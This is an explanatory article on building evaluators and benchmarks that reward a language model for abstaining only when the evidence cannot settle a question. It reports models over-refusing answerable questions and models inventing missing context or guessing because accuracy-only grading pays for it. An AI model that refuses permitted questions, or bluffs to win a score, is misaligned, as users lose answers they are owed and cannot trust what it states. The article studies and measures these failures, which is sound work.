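# Training evaluators to reward abstention only when the evidence is insufficient

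## Insufficient evidence, abstention and the evaluators that score it

In work on language models, abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. A committal answer gives one definite answer, whether right or wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models abstain, includes a simple example. The owner of a dog prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Any specific dose would be a guess, so a good model replies that the dose depends on the weight.

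How often a model gives such replies depends a good deal on how its developers scored it. They train and grade models with evaluators, which assign the scores and can be either a second model or a fixed rule. If a confident guess scores higher than "this cannot be determined", training pushes the model towards guessing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, points out that in science a wrong conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion, especially where the evidence is weak or incomplete. But a model that always abstains is useless. It therefore matters whether an evaluator's preference between answering and abstaining changes with the evidence.

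### How scores become behaviour

The standard training recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. Next, they collect comparisons between responses (on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT) and train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

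The raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, uses the customary labels "chosen" and "rejected", and notes that the ranking may come from people, from automatic checks or from other language models. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training assumes that the chance of preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends on the gap between their scores:

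$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred; if the gap is 2, the higher-scored response has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert stresses that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An abstention's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

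Nothing in the formula refers to evidence. If the prompt includes a passage, the reward model receives it too, but learns to use it only as far as the preference pairs require. If the chosen response in the data is nearly always the more definite one, the reward model can fit the data well by scoring definite answers higher, without using the passage.

A judge does similar work by following written instructions. Developers give a language model the instructions, a question and two responses, and ask for a verdict. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early and influential chat benchmark. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard the responses' order and length, and name one response or declare a tie. None of these criteria covers whether the question can be answered, and a judge is unlikely to find "this cannot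 be determined" deep or detailed. Some judges have a narrower task, such as the one Kirichenko and colleagues built, which decides only whether a response abstains. It was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Reinforcement learning then turns scores into behaviour. For any prompt, the policy gives every possible response some probability. The training program samples several responses, obtains their scores from the evaluator and changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In Lambert's account the policy $\pi$ then maximises

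$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance between the two models' response probabilities and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model trained on people's choices. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the task is to add up all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check may be a set of tests that the code has to pass. Recipes often combine both methods, and a judge can also supply the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement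 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats trained reward models, rule-based checks and judges as imperfect proxies.

Human preference labels and automatic checks have different problems with abstention. A human label records which response a person preferred, but not whether that person checked that the passage supported it. An automatic check avoids this ambiguity but needs a reference answer, so it can reward an abstention only if the training set includes unanswerable questions marked as such. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) observe in *Abstain-R1* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning assumes every question has a solution. Under that assumption, plain accuracy grading gives an abstention the same zero reward as a wrong answer.

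### A passage with and without its deciding sentence

Consider an invented passage of three sentences.

> Mara and Jon each bought a bicycle. One bicycle is red and the other is blue. Mara's bicycle is red.

The passage implies that Jon's bicycle is blue, though it never says so outright. Without the passage's last sentence, the bicycle could be red or blue. The question of its colour is then underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence is compatible with two or more answers. Outside knowledge cannot settle it either, because Mara and Jon are invented. The word "blue" appears in both versions of the passage, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by searching for the answer in the text.

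Take two candidate responses, "Blue" and "This cannot be determined". With two versions of the passage they make four outcomes.

| Response | Deciding sentence present | Deciding sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | Correct answer | False commitment |
| "This cannot be determined" | False abstention | Correct abstention |

A model makes a false commitment when it gives a definite answer on insufficient evidence, and a false abstention when it abstains despite sufficient evidence. Answering "Red" when given the full passage is an ordinary wrong answer and belongs to neither category. A false commitment is an error even if the answer happens to be true. If the last sentence of the passage were removed, a guess of "Blue" might well match the colour of Jon's bicycle, but the model would have no grounds for it.

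Outside toy examples, models often answer correctly without sufficient evidence, either by luck or from what they already know. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that when systems retrieved documents that were insufficient to answer a question, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the documents supported it.

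Joren and colleagues also give the most careful definition of sufficiency. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer exists given the information in it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, and a context that supports a false answer still counts as sufficient. The answer may combine facts from the context, but it may not depend on an invented link between them. For example, a text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient for the question of where Bob was born.

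One of their examples resembles the bicycle passage but is less clear-cut. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, the country is almost certainly France, but only a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France can conclude this. In practice, whether evidence is sufficient can depend on background knowledge and on a judgment that "almost certain" is certain enough. The bicycle passage avoids both complications, so it is a cleaner test than most real text.

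The task of answering a question from a passage or abstaining is older than chat assistants. *RefusalBench* (2025) credits its popularity to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions came with passages that lacked the answer.

### Four reasons for not answering

"I can't answer that" can describe several situations. In the bicycle and dog's prescription examples, the evidence does not settle the question. This depends on the question and its context, so it is true for every model. Kirichenko and colleagues call this underspecified context and distinguish it from questions that have no agreed answer, where more detail would not help.

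A model may also lack knowledge that exists. For example, the year a provincial railway station opened may be recorded in an archive, but one model has learned it and another has not. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes answerability, a function $a(x)$ of the query alone, from confidence $c(x,y)$, which depends on the particular model and its response.

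Sometimes the user's meaning is unclear. If a text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the question "What sport does Mia play?" can be answered from the text only after the user clarifies which Mia they mean. Liang and colleagues exclude such cases and study only questions that are "semantically clear" and still have no reliable answer.

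Finally, a model may refuse a request as harmful even when it knows the answer. Wen and colleagues include such refusals under human values in their survey, while Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on questions that nobody could answer definitively.

This section concerns missing evidence, which is easily confused with missing knowledge, partly because both call for the same words and partly because the usual abstention method, withholding an answer when the model's confidence in it is low, treats them alike. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested how well confidence distinguishes the two. He ran five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, and sorted the items into those a model answered correctly, those it could have answered but got wrong, and those with no answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the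 smallest model, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Confidence separated correct answers from the other two groups but hardly distinguished those groups from each other.

Wagner then trained simple classifiers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers given the models' output confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67, while those given the models' internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99. The activation scores overstate how well the models distinguish the two kinds of question, because the benchmark words them differently enough that a classifier given only the question's text scored 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false premises, the scores were 0.50 to 0.58 for confidence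 and 0.69 to 0.73 for activations. These tests did not delete sentences from passages, so they bear on the bicycle case only indirectly. They do suggest that an evaluator that relies on an answer's confidence will confuse a model's ignorance with missing evidence, and that it has to compare the answer with the passage instead.

### The preference has to reverse

The requirement on an evaluator follows from the table. Keep the question and the two responses fixed, and change only the deciding sentence. The evaluator should prefer "Blue" when the sentence is present and "This cannot be determined" when it is absent. Write $d(x)$ for the score of the abstention minus the score of the answer, $x^{+}$ for the prompt with the deciding sentence and $x^{-}$ for the prompt without it. Then the requirement is

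$$d(x^{+}) < 0 < d(x^{-})$$

An evaluator that always prefers the answer gets $x^{+}$ right and $x^{-}$ wrong, and one that always prefers abstention does the reverse. Either can score well on a test dominated by one kind of question. If 80% of the questions are answerable, the evaluator that always prefers the answer scores 80% without using the passages, and if none are, the one that always prefers abstention scores 100%.

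The discrimination gap is the rate at which an evaluator prefers abstention on unanswerable items minus the rate at which it does so on answerable ones. A perfect evaluator has a gap of 1, while one that always prefers abstention or always prefers an answer has a gap of 0. A stricter measure gives credit only when the evaluator is right on both the answerable and unanswerable versions of a passage. Random guessing then succeeds on a quarter of the pairs, and a constant preference succeeds on none. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that evaluators frequently prefer an attempted answer even when the context is insufficient.

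Training on a constant preference does not teach a policy when to abstain. For the objective with the drift penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of abstaining rather than answering by $e^{d(x)/\beta}$. Suppose a policy chooses between the two responses about Jon's bicycle and at first abstains one time in ten on either version of the passage. Let $\beta = 1$. An evaluator with $d = -4$ on both versions reduces abstention to 0.2% on both, while one with $d = +4$ on both raises it to 86%. Only an evaluator whose preference reverses, with $d = +4$ when the sentence is missing and $d = -4$ when it is present, produces a policy that abstains 86% of the time without the sentence and 0.2% of the time with it. If the policy's odds of abstaining already differed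 slightly between the two versions before training, a constant preference would leave the ratio between those odds unchanged.

Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction. The push gets stronger as $\beta$ shrinks, and Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers removed the penalty altogether. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its weight on whichever response scores higher, which depends only on the sign of $d$.

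This also limits the obvious repair of adding a fixed bonus to every abstention. An evaluator with $d(x^{-}) = -1$ and $d(x^{+}) = -5$ always prefers the answer, but less strongly when the deciding sentence is missing. A bonus of 3 changes the two values to $+2$ and $-2$, as required. If both values are $-3$, no bonus works, because any bonus large enough to change one preference also changes the other. Even when a bonus works for one question, the same bonus has to work for every question in the training set, and scores for different questions may lie in different ranges.

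## How benchmarks establish that a question cannot be answered

To test whether an evaluator prefers answers when the evidence is sufficient and abstention when it isn't, researchers need pairs of reliably labelled questions, one answerable from the evidence and one not. Labelling a question "unanswerable" is harder than writing an answer key, because the annotator has to rule out every possible answer in the text instead of finding one that works. An evaluator trained on questions wrongly labelled "unanswerable" learns to penalise good answers.

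Benchmark builders mostly use one of four methods. They delete the evidence, remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question, collect questions that nobody has answered, or build problems in which no single answer provably follows.

### Deleting the evidence

Deletion, which made the question about Jon's bicycle unanswerable, is easy to automate. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science questions that open with some context and made a copy of each with all the context removed, keeping the original as the answerable version. But removing all the context leaves a visibly incomplete question, such as "How much did she pay in total?" with no mention of who she is or what she bought. A model can learn to recognize such questions without comparing question and evidence. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning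 Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses school arithmetic problems from a benchmark called QuestBench, each with only one variable removed.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) shows how much the method of deleting evidence matters in a fact-checking experiment. A fact verifier reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Qiu and colleagues trained the same small model on several versions of a scientific dataset that differed only in the evidence attached to the "not enough information" items. The verifier trained with a fixed placeholder as that evidence scored perfectly on new placeholder items and zero on items with relevant but inconclusive evidence. It also recognised none of 54 hard items that people had checked, giving the right label an average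 probability of 1.3%. Training with unrelated passages raised the share recognised to 22%, and training with related passages that do not settle the claim raised it to 68 or 69%.

A 7-billion-parameter chat model did well on the hard items before any training, but its performance collapsed in the same way after fine-tuning on placeholders. Checking claims against evidence is close to an evaluator's job, so building preference pairs by blanking out passages risks damaging an ability the evaluator already has.

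Careful deletion has the opposite weakness, because the remaining text may still answer the question. Annotators rejected 10.8% of the 250 hard candidates they examined, some because the evidence still supported or refuted the claim and others because they were ambiguous or invalid. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the score, how each label was constructed.

*RefusalBench*, a test of when models decline to answer from documents, uses other models to catch such errors. It starts with answerable pairs of question and passage and uses 176 recipes to introduce six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that facts cannot supply. Each defect comes in three intensities. At the lowest, a competent model should still answer, so these cases test for excessive caution.

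Several models then carried out the recipes, and an item survived only if all of them approved it. Unanimity mattered because models approved their own items more often than one another's (91.0% against 82.1% on the single-document set). An expert who checked 180 surviving items from each set still rejected some, passing 93.1% of the single-document sample and 88.3% of the multi-document sample. Missing information and ambiguity were the hardest defects to produce. On the single-document set, the better generators had 75 to 85% of such items approved, against more than 95% for contradictions, which suggests that adding a conflicting fact is easier than cleanly removing a fact.

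The finished benchmark has 1,600 single-document and 1,506 multi-document items, and *RefusalBench* reports results for over 30 models from 2025 or earlier. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% on single-document items (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% on multi-document items (DeepSeek-R1). A refusal counted only if the model also named the right defect, so these figures understate how often models declined. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

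### What the model remembers

Deleting a sentence removes a fact from the prompt, but the model may still have learned that fact in training. The definition of sufficient context avoids this problem because it depends only on the question and its context. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition as instructions, with one worked example, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult items. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the context agreed with the human labels on 81%, and this method needs a reference answer, which is unavailable when a system is in use. The labeller makes it practical to sort whole datasets, though it mislabelled about eight of the 115 items.

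Models got some answers right on insufficient context by chance, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has even odds of being correct. In other cases, the context supplied some of the necessary facts and the model supplied the rest. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film, and the question asked which role one of them had played in a television series. A model that had memorized the role could answer. Joren and colleagues think memorized facts explain most of the correct answers.

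Whether an evaluator should reward a correct answer from memory depends on the task. If the user asked for an answer from the document only, the model should abstain when the document doesn't contain one. Otherwise, a correct answer from memory is useful. The ideal model for Joren and colleagues abstains only when context and memory together are insufficient, so a label for that standard has to cover both.

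A benchmark can establish that a question is unanswerable by drawing it from material published after the evidence was collected. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) froze a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 unanswerable questions from pages created later. Another 700 questions have answers in the frozen pages. One unanswerable question asks about the protection offered by copper horse armour, which the wiki first documented in July 2025; the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. A model whose training data ended before July could not have learned the answer, and a search of the frozen pages would not find it. To check whether models had already learned the answers, Thakur and colleagues asked them the questions without providing any documents. The labels become unreliable as newer models are trained on the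 later pages, so the benchmark needs to be regenerated with a later cut-off.

The search step returned the passage with the answer for only 91.0% of the answerable questions, so some apparent false abstentions may be reasonable given the passages the model received.

Dating also reveals a response that is easy to mistake for abstention. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 armour points. The model had no way of knowing that the item did not exist. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and don't count it as abstention.

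In *DeclineCraft*, which tested 27 models, some with and without extended reasoning, supplying documents significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting a model request further searches then lowered it in 30 of 40. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date had a significant association with correct abstention. Joren and colleagues had earlier reported that documents made models abstain less, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate falling from 84.1% to 52%. The two results are compatible because the earlier figures cover all questions, including those that the documents made answerable, while *DeclineCraft* measures correct abstention only on unanswerable ones.

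### Removing the right option

A benchmark builder can make a multiple-choice question unanswerable by changing only the options. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions from findings in Arctic research papers and gave each question two versions. The first version offers the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models, all set to high reasoning effort, answered each version three times, giving 9,312 responses.

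| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer absent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

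The last column shows the discrimination gap, applied here to a model's own choices. The gap averages 5.05 points, and only the increases for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models differ far more in how often they abstain overall than in how they respond to the missing answer.

The models did not see the papers, so they had to rely on memory. A model that had never learned the finding had good reason to abstain on both versions, so what Wilcox and colleagues count as false abstention includes cases where the model lacked the knowledge to answer. But missing knowledge does not explain all the results. The aggregate scores imply that ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose the right option about 52% of the time when it was available, twice the rate of random guessing among the four answers, but almost always picked a wrong option when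 the right one was removed.

This method works only if the replacement option is wrong. An option meant to be wrong may be partly true, or true of a different season or region. The Arctic pipeline therefore kept an option only if the source paper contradicted it, because a statement the paper doesn't address could still be true. Language models did these checks, no Arctic specialist reviewed the items, and the remaining error rate is unknown.

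### Questions without known answers and problems with provable gaps

Some questions are unanswerable without alteration because nobody knows the answer. AbstentionBench includes several collections of these questions, and models performed almost perfectly on one of them, Known Unknowns. That result may be less impressive than it sounds, because such questions usually have no answerable counterpart and a model may recognise them by their subject or phrasing.

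If a question is labelled unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the label may become wrong when someone finds it. AbstentionBench has a related problem with FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question unanswerable if its correct answer had changed since the most recent knowledge cut-off among the models they tested. That label could be wrong for a model with newer training data.

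Formal problems avoid both difficulties. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models lists of preferences and asked what followed from them. If someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and preferences are transitive, they prefer *a* to *c*. If no chain of stated comparisons connects *a* and *d* in either direction, their order is undetermined. An algorithm can establish this quickly, so no annotator has to judge it. The same list can supply both determined and undetermined questions.

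GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B each answered 30 queries of each type. Accuracy was much lower on undetermined questions than on the others, and near zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was absent from a list, and largest when nothing was visibly missing and the model had to work out that no conclusion followed.

Hosseini and colleagues could also identify what the models had assumed. When the stated preferences over single items did not determine which of two bundles was better, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it held one item and the other held twenty. Their responses seldom stated this assumption. The gap hardly changed when Hosseini and colleagues rescored the responses to give credit to those that named their assumption. The rescoring addressed the objection that making such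 an assumption is a sensible way to be helpful, and that the "undetermined" label holds only under the strict formal reading.

High accuracy on the undetermined questions could also be misleading. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B did well on undetermined comparisons of two items partly because they stopped searching early, so they also called items incomparable when a chain did exist. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise undetermined cases, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option on determined ones too.

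### Partial and misleading evidence

The methods so far give each question one of two labels, but real documents often cover only part of a question. Joren and colleagues label such a context insufficient and leave a graded score to future work. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, which grades evidence at five levels. One level is partial support from which the answer can still be inferred. Zhang and Wu report that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts.

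Mohammadi's pilot study scores each part of a question separately. A user might ask about a course's tuition fees, living costs and rules on part-time work when the supplied material covers only two of the three. Across 30 such cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and point out what it did not cover reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. The high initial rates were therefore mostly due to missing instructions.

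The remaining errors were subtler, with answers claiming more than the material supported. For example, when the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, the answer was a flat "no". Judges had trouble assessing these answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and no extra instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 10 points higher than Llama at keeping to what the material covered. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the difference disappeared. Thirty cases by one writer are limited evidence, but a comparison that depends on the choice of judge is a poor basis for ranking models.

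Evidence may also look sufficient and be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of two datasets, with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading passages. To create the misleading passages, software replaced the correct name, year or number in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one, which was feasible for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the time when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% of the time when it was misleading. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

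These may not be failures to abstain. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a doctored passage counts as sufficient. The prompts also told the models to use only the supplied context, so a model that repeated the planted name was following instructions. If someone changed the last sentence of the bicycle passage to "Mara's bicycle is blue", an evaluator that saw only the passage should prefer the answer "Red".

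Catching the error requires a second source. Setiawan used each model's memory, also asking the question without passages and abstaining when a confident answer from memory conflicted with the answer from the context. This reduced the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. These items test whether evidence is true, so mixing them with missing-evidence items would teach an evaluator to penalise answers that the passage supports.

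### Measuring abstention

Once questions are labelled answerable or unanswerable, four counts describe a model's behaviour: correct abstentions, false abstentions, answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable ones. Most studies combine them as follows.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

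$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. The false-commitment rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, which equals 1 minus recall. The discrimination gap is recall minus the false-abstention rate.

Suppose a test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. One model abstains on every question. Another abstains on 15 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones.

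| Measure | Always abstains | Abstains selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20/20 = 1.00 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Precision | 20/100 = 0.20 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| False-abstention rate | 80/80 = 1.00 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered. That is reasonable for describing those models, but training on recall alone would reward a model for abstaining on every question, since doing so gives perfect recall.

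F1 can still reward constant abstention, because it depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions are unanswerable, constant abstention has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The Arctic benchmark has this balance, and the highest F1 among its eight models was 0.618, for ChatGPT Astra. A program that always chose "I abstain from answering" would have scored higher. (The Arctic study adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator of recall, but constant abstention produces none, so its recall is still 1.) The discrimination gap does not depend on the mix, and it gives this program zero.

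Setiawan computes the false-abstention rate only over questions that the model answers correctly when given fully supportive passages, so that the rate does not include abstentions on questions beyond the model's ability.

### Reasoning models and unsolvable problems

AbstentionBench became the standard reference on abstention after its release in June 2025. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on it. Recall ranged from almost perfect on Known Unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset, and larger models did little better than small ones. In the most widely noticed result, two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite final answer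 even after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

Later work has mostly supported this finding. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary chat versions and found the reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to answering. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than human volunteers, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. *RefusalBench* found no benefit from extended reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots, found that higher reasoning effort reduced abstention in GPT 5.4.

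*DeclineCraft* compared the same model with reasoning on and off, which is cleaner than comparing separately trained models. Without documents, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. With documents, the effect varied by model. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the effect of reasoning changed under a looser rule that counted those denials as abstentions, so reasoning partly changes how a model declines.

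Reasoning models often identify the missing information and answer anyway. In the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the models identified it within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked inside five models for signs of the same recognition as they worked on unanswerable mathematics problems from the SUM dataset. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they properly abstained in only 16.9 to 54.2% of cases. Otherwise they made up the missing details or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

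Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. They also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had looped, the model correctly abstained at least once when interrupted.

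The classifiers are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they may appear, because they read activations produced during the reasoning and may partly detect doubts the model had already written down. The interruptions are stronger evidence, because they show that a model can produce the right response and still not give it as its final one. When Liu and colleagues monitored the activations and prompted the models to abstain at the right moment, correct abstention rose to between 60.9 and 78.2%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 points. A good part of the failure therefore lies in the model's choice of final response, which is what an evaluator's scores train.

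## How scoring rules make guessing or abstaining pay

The simplest evaluators are fixed scoring rules, such as one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. They have no learned preferences, so we can calculate the incentives they create with arithmetic.

### Why guessing pays under accuracy grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know an answer should guess, because a guess might earn the point and a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Developers optimise models for tests of this kind, which Kalai and colleagues argue is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

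The formal argument covers any grader that scores every response 0 or 1, with 0 for every abstention and 1 for at least one answer. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Since at least one answer is correct, $p$ is above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however little the model knows. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday scores higher on average by guessing a date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by saying it doesn't know.

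OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

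Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable response that contains false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will achieve little while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

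The argument shows whether guessing or abstaining scores higher, but not how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes two ways a benchmark can influence models. If it is also used as training data, it changes the model directly, because reinforcement learning rewards guesses that turn out right. Otherwise, it influences models only through developers' choices about which ones to release.

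### Putting a price on errors

To discourage guessing, a rule can give 1 point for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Accuracy grading is the case $\lambda = 0$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. This result is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

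| Penalty $\lambda$ | Abstention threshold | Expected score at $p=0.6$ | At $p=0.8$ | At $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 or 3 and abstain when it is 9. Over a whole test, a model scores higher than it would by always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. With $\lambda = 1$, the two SimpleQA results become −4 points per hundred questions for GPT-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. The penalty reverses their ranking, but both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

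Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. For any rewards $R_c$ for a correct answer, $R_w$ for a wrong one and $R_a$ for an abstention, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}$$

Giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining creates the same threshold, $p^* = 0.75$, as giving 1, −3 and 0. Ravikumar points out that the ranking of models also depends only on $p^*$, since rules with the same threshold differ only in the scale and starting point of their scores.

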